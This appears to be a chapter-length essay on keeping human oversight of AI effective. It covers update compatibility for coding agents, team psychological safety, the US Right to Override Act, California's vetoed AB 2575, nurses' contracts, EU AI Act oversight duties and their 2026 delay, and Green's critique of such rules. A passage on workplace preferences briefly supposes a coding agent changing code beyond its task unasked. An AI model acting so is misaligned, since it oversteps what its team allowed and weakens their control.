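Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update introduced no new errors (Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares, for example), and these teams did better than before. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. Those teams did worse than teams whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because the players had to learn its weaknesses again.

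The researchers measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

An update that introduces no new errors has a compatibility score of 100%. Bansal and colleagues also trained real classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved every classifier, but compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%.

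A coding agent can become more accurate while its team's results get worse. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, 300 to a database and 700 to the pages that users see. The agent's old version gets 90% of them right, and developers have learned that most of its errors are in the database changes. They check all the database changes, correct nine out of ten errors there, and accept the page changes unread.

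| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the agent gets right | 90% | 93% |
| Errors in the database | 90 | 20 |
| Errors in the pages | 10 | 50 |
| Errors left after checking | 9 + 10 = 19 | 2 + 50 = 52 |
| Changes right in the end | 98.1% | 94.8% |

The new version of the agent makes 30 fewer errors, but 33 more reach users. With 70 errors in total, the team does worse than before if more than 13 of them are in the pages. If the errors had been split between the two areas in the same proportion as before, only about 13 would have reached users, and the team would have got 98.7% right.

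A high compatibility score would not have prevented this. If 40 of the 50 errors in the pages are new and the database has no new errors, the score is 860 ÷ 900, or almost 96%. The score counts every new error equally, but new errors do the most damage where people have stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues have a second definition that accounts for this. An update is "locally compatible" with a particular user if it introduces no new errors in the cases where that user trusts the system.

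Developers of AI can reduce the problem by penalising new errors during training. Bansal and colleagues did this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on cases that the old version got right

A larger *λ* makes the new version more compatible with the old one. Up to a point, compatibility improved with little loss of accuracy, but beyond that, further gains reduced accuracy more. New errors are much harder to define for a coding agent than for a classifier, because a classifier has a fixed list of possible answers, while an agent can write the same program in thousands of ways.

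Switching models can also change how an agent works with its teammates, as well as its accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that models with nearly the same general capability differed by up to 11 points as teammates. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 72% of tests of taking initiative, such as helping a struggling colleague without being asked, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 54%. A team that switched from Opus to Fable might wait for help that no longer came. The teammates in this benchmark were scripts and other AI models, so the differences may not be the same with people.

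Bansal's players learned after every round whether Marvin had been right, but a fault in software may not appear for months, by which time the team may be using another version of the agent. Teams can shorten the delay by keeping a set of past tasks, including ones the old version did well, and running every new version on them before relaxing their checks. Developers can also tell each other about unfamiliar mistakes the agent makes.

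### What colleagues tell each other about AI's work

Developers who supervise coding agents can find themselves having to admit a new kind of mistake to colleagues, such as accepting code without reading it. Psychological safety should make that easier, but hardly anyone has studied it in teams that use AI to write software. In *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams*, Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues (2026) mapped 112 studies published between 2006 and June 2026, and only two contributed to their theme on using AI in ways that support psychological safety. Their search terms did not mention AI, so they may have missed some studies, but they too list AI-supported collaboration as a research gap.

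The wider literature also provides weak evidence about cause and effect. Much of it is qualitative or conceptual, and few studies follow teams over time. Manzoor and colleagues found many recommendations for improving psychological safety but little evidence about which ones work or have lasting effects.

Eleven of the studies reported unclear roles or goals as a barrier to psychological safety. If nobody knows who should have read the code an agent wrote, a developer who asks about it may seem to be accusing a colleague or admitting fault herself. Besides establishing who has to act, clear roles may therefore help people speak up.

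People also disagree about what AI's role should be. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534, in many kinds of job besides programming. Of those surveyed, 732 rated 75 qualities for a human co-worker and 802 rated the same qualities for an AI. Respondents disagreed about whether AI should take initiative or be responsible for outcomes. In a team divided on this, one developer may be pleased that an agent fixed an extra fault, while another asks who allowed it to change that code.

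These are the stated preferences of employees at one company that sells AI tools, and they don't show which arrangement produces better work. The employees also described what they expected from each other when somebody passed on work done with AI. The researchers call these expectations "AI work etiquette", which covers how people prepare, share and take responsibility for such work.

Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of US desk workers said they had received poor AI-generated work and estimated that dealing with it took 3.4 hours a month. The sender saves time by leaving more work for the recipient. Saying that AI was involved would help the recipient decide how closely to check, but other studies they cite found that people who disclose their use of AI lose colleagues' trust and seem less competent. A developer who writes "the agent did this part and I haven't read it"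 on a pull request gives the reviewer the information he needs. If her team thinks less of her for it, she will probably leave the note out next time.

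## Laws that give staff the right, role and training to overrule AI

Legislators have tried to give staff some of what they need to overrule AI. In the US, a Senate bill would give health workers a right to override AI systems and protect them from punishment for doing so. In the EU, the AI Act will require many employers to have competent people with authority oversee AI. But even if a law stopped a company from dismissing a developer who admits that she hasn't read her agent's code, her colleagues could still think less of her.

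### The Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would let health workers override an AI system's output whenever they judged it appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. The bill also covers people who decide for an insurer whether to pay for a treatment, and software as simple as an algorithm based on a clinical guideline. Senator Ed Markey, who introduced it in October 2025, said he had heard from nurses who could not override clinical software without someone else's permission, MeriTalk reports.

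This would settle whether a nurse can overrule the AI, but not whether she can overrule a doctor who relies on it. If a doctor orders fluids because of a risk score, a nurse who refuses is contradicting the doctor as well as the score. The bill protects her judgement within her "scope of practice" but does not specify whether her judgement or the doctor's prevails.

Employers would have to train staff in five subjects:

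- how to use the system
- when overriding it is appropriate
- how to override it
- how its developers built it, and from what data
- its limitations, including possible bias

Learning when to override an AI system is much harder than learning how, which may take five minutes. The experiments with simulated spacecraft suggest that people mainly learn to catch the kinds of failure they have practised. The bill requires neither practice with wrong output nor new training when the system changes.

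Each employer would also need a committee on its AI systems, with at least as many non-managers as managers and members from any union. It would meet at least quarterly to review the employer's policies and suggest improvements. The employer would have to review those suggestions, along with staff feedback about outputs that people often have to override. This could help an organisation learn, because a nurse's complaint could then reach somebody who can fix the system. But the employer would not have to adopt any suggestion, and Hawley's warnings about Patriot also reached people who could have acted on them.

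The bill also would not require a nurse to tell anyone that she had overridden the system. The Romanian survey's results might suggest that nurses who feel unsafe override alerts without telling anyone. If so, the bill would protect them from punishment, but the next nurse would still face the same error.

LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) lists three Democratic sponsors and no action since the Senate referred the bill to its health committee on the day Markey introduced it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

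### What a ban on retaliation can reach

The bill's definition of punishment includes dismissal, demotion, a more burdensome schedule, a bad performance review, unsuitable duties and the loss of training opportunities. A separate ban on retaliation covers intimidation and harassment. It protects people who file a complaint, ask their employer for help with a concern about AI, or discuss a possible breach of the law with a colleague.

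The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 for each violation and up to $769,870 for each repeat violation. Workers could sue for up to three times their losses. A court could also award $5,000 to $20,000 if the employer had punished someone for an override, and $10,000 to $100,000 if it had retaliated against someone for complaining or seeking help. The higher range for retaliation makes sense, because a complaint can lead the hospital to fix the system for everyone.

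Workers would also have a fairly good chance of proving their case. For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill uses the same burden of proof as a law that protects aviation whistleblowers. A nurse would have to show only that her override contributed to her punishment. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the override.

The bill's training and committee requirements have weaker enforcement. If a hospital never trained its nurses, the nurses could complain to the Department of Health and Human Services, and a state attorney general could sue, but the bill gives the nurses no right to sue over the lack of training.

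The bill supports psychological safety by addressing punishment by the employer and the worst kinds of humiliation. It does not cover a doctor who sighs when a junior nurse wakes him, or colleagues who joke for months about her false alarm. The law could therefore help a nurse a lot if she keeps quiet because she fears for her job, but it would help very little if she fears looking foolish. The successful heart surgeons told their teams that they needed their input, but a court cannot make a surgeon say this sincerely.

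Staff would still have two other fears. The bill gives no protection from malpractice claims, so a nurse who overrode a correct alert could keep her job and still lose a lawsuit. Patients need that remedy, but the risk of a lawsuit gives her a reason to follow the machine when she is unsure. The bill also bans punishment only for overrides, so it would not help a nurse whose hospital disciplined her for following an alert that turned out to be wrong.

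### California's vetoed bill and a contract in the Bronx

California's legislature tried to protect staff in both situations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in April, explains that it would have barred employers from retaliating against workers for overriding the technology or for complying with it. Staff would also have received details of each AI tool, including its known limitations, at least 90 days before its first use and before any material change. That notice could have warned them that their knowledge of a system was about to go out of date, a problem the federal bill does not address. The California Assembly's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), a later analysis, describes disclosure rules that cover only clinical decision support systems but still include a notice of the right to override.

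The bill would also have prevented a hospital or developer from escaping liability when AI harms a patient by arguing that a worker's failure to override the AI broke the link between its conduct and the harm. National Nurses United (2026), a union, welcomed this as a way to stop companies from making scapegoats of staff. Elish calls workers who take the blame in this way a moral crumple zone.

The state's medical and hospital associations were among the opponents. The coalition argued in a letter to senators, the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), that health workers use AI only to assist with care decisions, not to make them. That may accurately describe who formally decides, but AI can still influence the decision. The charge nurse who pointed to a sepsis alert and insisted on fluids was also formally using AI only for assistance.

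The bill passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026). He had earlier signed two laws on AI in health care, described in Pluribus News' *Calif. sets guardrails for AI in health care*. One concerns insurers' coverage decisions and the other requires health providers to tell patients when they use generative AI in messages, but neither gives staff a right to override AI.

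Some nurses have won such protection through their unions instead. Nurses at Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, went back to work in February 2026 after a 41-day strike. According to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026), the nurses' contract bars the hospital from requiring AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions. The hospital must also meet with the union if AI reduces staffing or undermines patient care.

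Within months, the two sides were arguing about what these clauses cover. Montefiore eliminated the jobs of 12 nurses who checked that staff had coded treatments so that insurance would pay, and gave the work to a contractor, Datavant. The union filed a grievance because the hospital had not held a meeting first, and filed a second grievance by December. A spokesperson called the tool a "nonclinical program", and executives say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses. If the hospital's description is correct, the AI clause may not apply.

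The federal bill defines AI more broadly and might cover such a tool. But it would not stop a hospital from abolishing a job, and a nurse who no longer makes the decision cannot use a right to override AI.

Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh have also won AI protections in a new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). Contracts like these cover far fewer people than a law would, but researchers could use them to test whether a formal right changes what nurses do. They could compare how often nurses override alerts and voice doubts before and after a contract takes effect, and at similar hospitals without one.

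### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of work, but its oversight rules apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops or sells a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since explaining the bias to students in Skitka's experiment reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors.

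Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, although the law can waive this for police and border control. Separate checks should catch more errors than Skitka's pairs did at a shared screen, as long as the second person does not see the first person's answer and has evidence beyond the system's match.

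Article 26, also from the European Commission, requires the deployer to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. It must monitor the system and suspend its use if the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

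These duties come closer to role clarity than a bare right to override, because someone must hold the job of overseeing the system. But the employer can organise the work as it likes. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart may name the head of a department as overseer without showing whether the clerk on duty is allowed to reject the system's output, or whether her colleagues know that she is.

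Article 4 concerns AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI systems sensibly. It applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones.

| Provision | Condition it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US bill: right to override | Role clarity | Who decides when a doctor has accepted the AI's advice |
| US bill: ban on punishment and retaliation | Psychological safety | How colleagues react to a doubt |
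| US bill: training and committee | Continuous learning | Whether staff practise with errors, and whether managers act on suggestions |
| AI Act, Article 14: systems that people can understand, override and stop | Role clarity and continuous learning | Whether people notice errors |
| AI Act, Article 26: competent overseers with authority and support | Role clarity and continuous learning | How much competence and support is enough |
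| AI Act, Article 4: AI literacy | Continuous learning | Whether staff learn anything useful |

None of these three EU articles prevents an employer from punishing someone who overrides an AI system, although other EU or national laws may. Authority to override implies some protection, but a manager can grant that authority on paper and still give the worst shifts to the overseer who is most sceptical of the system.

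### What the EU changed in 2026

In July 2026, before most of these duties had begun, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

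Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. New copies of the same model are also exempt while the design stays the same. A private clinic could therefore buy a diagnostic system in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer, if the first copy went on sale in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

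The amendment may also change which rules cover a product. Where other EU product law protects people at least as well, the Commission can limit Article 14, but not Article 26. Industrial machinery moves out of the Act's main rules entirely and, like aviation, comes under its own. The Commission must add the Act's requirements on human oversight by design to the machinery rules, but Article 26 is not on the list of provisions to carry over. A factory worker might then use a machine designed for human oversight while her employer has no matching duty to give her training, authority and support.

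The change to Article 4 took effect at once. From February 2025, employers had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Now they must "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU argued that the old duty was too burdensome, especially for small companies.

A company could probably meet the new duty with a short online course, even if staff soon forgot what it taught. Article 26 is stricter because it requires overseers to have the necessary competence, but it does not apply until December 2027. Of the two duties, only the weaker one binds employers before then.

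### Whether people with authority catch errors

All these rules assume that people who are allowed to overrule an AI system will do so when it is wrong. Green (2021) challenges this assumption in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, including an early draft of the AI Act. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

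Green argues that a restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to evade, since an agency can have an employee approve whatever the algorithm recommends. Giving that employee real discretion may not help, because people are bad at judging which recommendations are wrong. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

People also override algorithms when they shouldn't. In several US jurisdictions, judges had all the authority they needed to reject recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often did, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. One plausible reason for the extra detentions is that the public may blame a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but rarely for detaining someone who would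 not have committed one.

Green concludes from this that oversight rules can make things worse. If officials believe a human check will catch the errors, they may buy an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected. When it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to check it.

But newer rules demand more than authority. The US bill requires training, and Article 26 requires competence and support. These requirements matter because an overseer with more time and independent evidence might have done better than the Patriot operator who shot down the Tornado. Green himself cites a study in which staff overrode many of the errors made by a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

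The reply is only partly convincing. Green points out that none of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight, and Article 26 does not define "necessary" competence either. An employer could count 20 hours of training as competence, but physicians with that much training still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. The Commission now has to issue guidelines on Article 26, and it would make them more useful by telling employers to measure whether overseers catch errors.

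Green proposes moving the main check to before adoption. A government agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

A hospital could adapt this by planting errors in a trial of its risk score. It would buy the score only if nurses using it did better than nurses without it and caught enough of the dangerous errors. Such trials would cost money and delay useful systems, and a software update could make the results obsolete. But the hospital would have measured how often nurses catch the errors, instead of assuming that they do.

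Even a well-tested system will sometimes be wrong about a patient when the nurse can see the problem. The nurse who noticed the dialysis catheter, for example, needed to be able to refuse the fluids at once. Even if most people are poor at finding errors, the right to override is worth having for such cases, as long as nobody treats it as proof that the system is safe.

### Who may see a nurse's overrides

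To improve people's judgement, a hospital would ideally know which advice each person followed and which advice was right. The US bill would restrict this by requiring employers to prohibit the sharing of data on whether a particular person followed or overrode the AI, or on any group small enough to identify its members. Employers could still share such data to inform patients about decisions in their care, and in legal cases over malpractice, negligence or other breaches of the law.

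Staff have reason to want this privacy. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), call-centre nurses at the health company Kaiser Permanente complained that surveillance tools and AI put speed and cost savings ahead of quality and safety. If managers ranked nurses by how often they overrode an alert, nurses might follow alerts they doubted to protect their ranking. Keeping override data from managers prevents them from using it to punish staff, whereas a ban on retaliation helps only after someone has been punished.

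But averages can hide what individuals need to learn. Suppose that two nurses each receive 200 alerts, 170 right and 30 wrong, and that rejecting a wrong alert corrects the error.

| | Right alerts followed | Wrong alerts rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse who follows everything | 170 of 170 | 0 of 30 | 85% |
| Nurse who rejects freely | 85 of 170 | 24 of 30 | 54.5% |
| Both together | 255 of 340 | 24 of 60 | about 70% |

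A trainer who saw only the bottom row would probably tell both nurses to follow the alerts more often. That would help the second nurse, but the first already follows every alert and needs to learn to recognise the wrong ones. Individual results, like the detection rates that Zhou's unit reports for each doctor, would show the trainer this difference.

The loss is smaller for learning about the AI itself. DLA Piper, a law firm, advises organisations to record and analyse overrides and to use patterns of disagreement to improve training and the system. A hospital can do that without staff names. If nurses override 60% of the alerts about dialysis patients and 10% of the others, the committee has good reason to examine how the score works for dialysis patients. The US bill expressly lets employers review how well their AI systems perform.

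Hospitals could also give each nurse her own results in private, or let her discuss them with a trainer who has no say over her pay or shifts. It is unclear whether the bill would allow this, because it does not define "sharing" and makes no exception for the nurse herself. An amendment could let her see her own record and decide who else may see it. Some nurses who most need help might then show their records to nobody, but they could still see which alerts they had misjudged.
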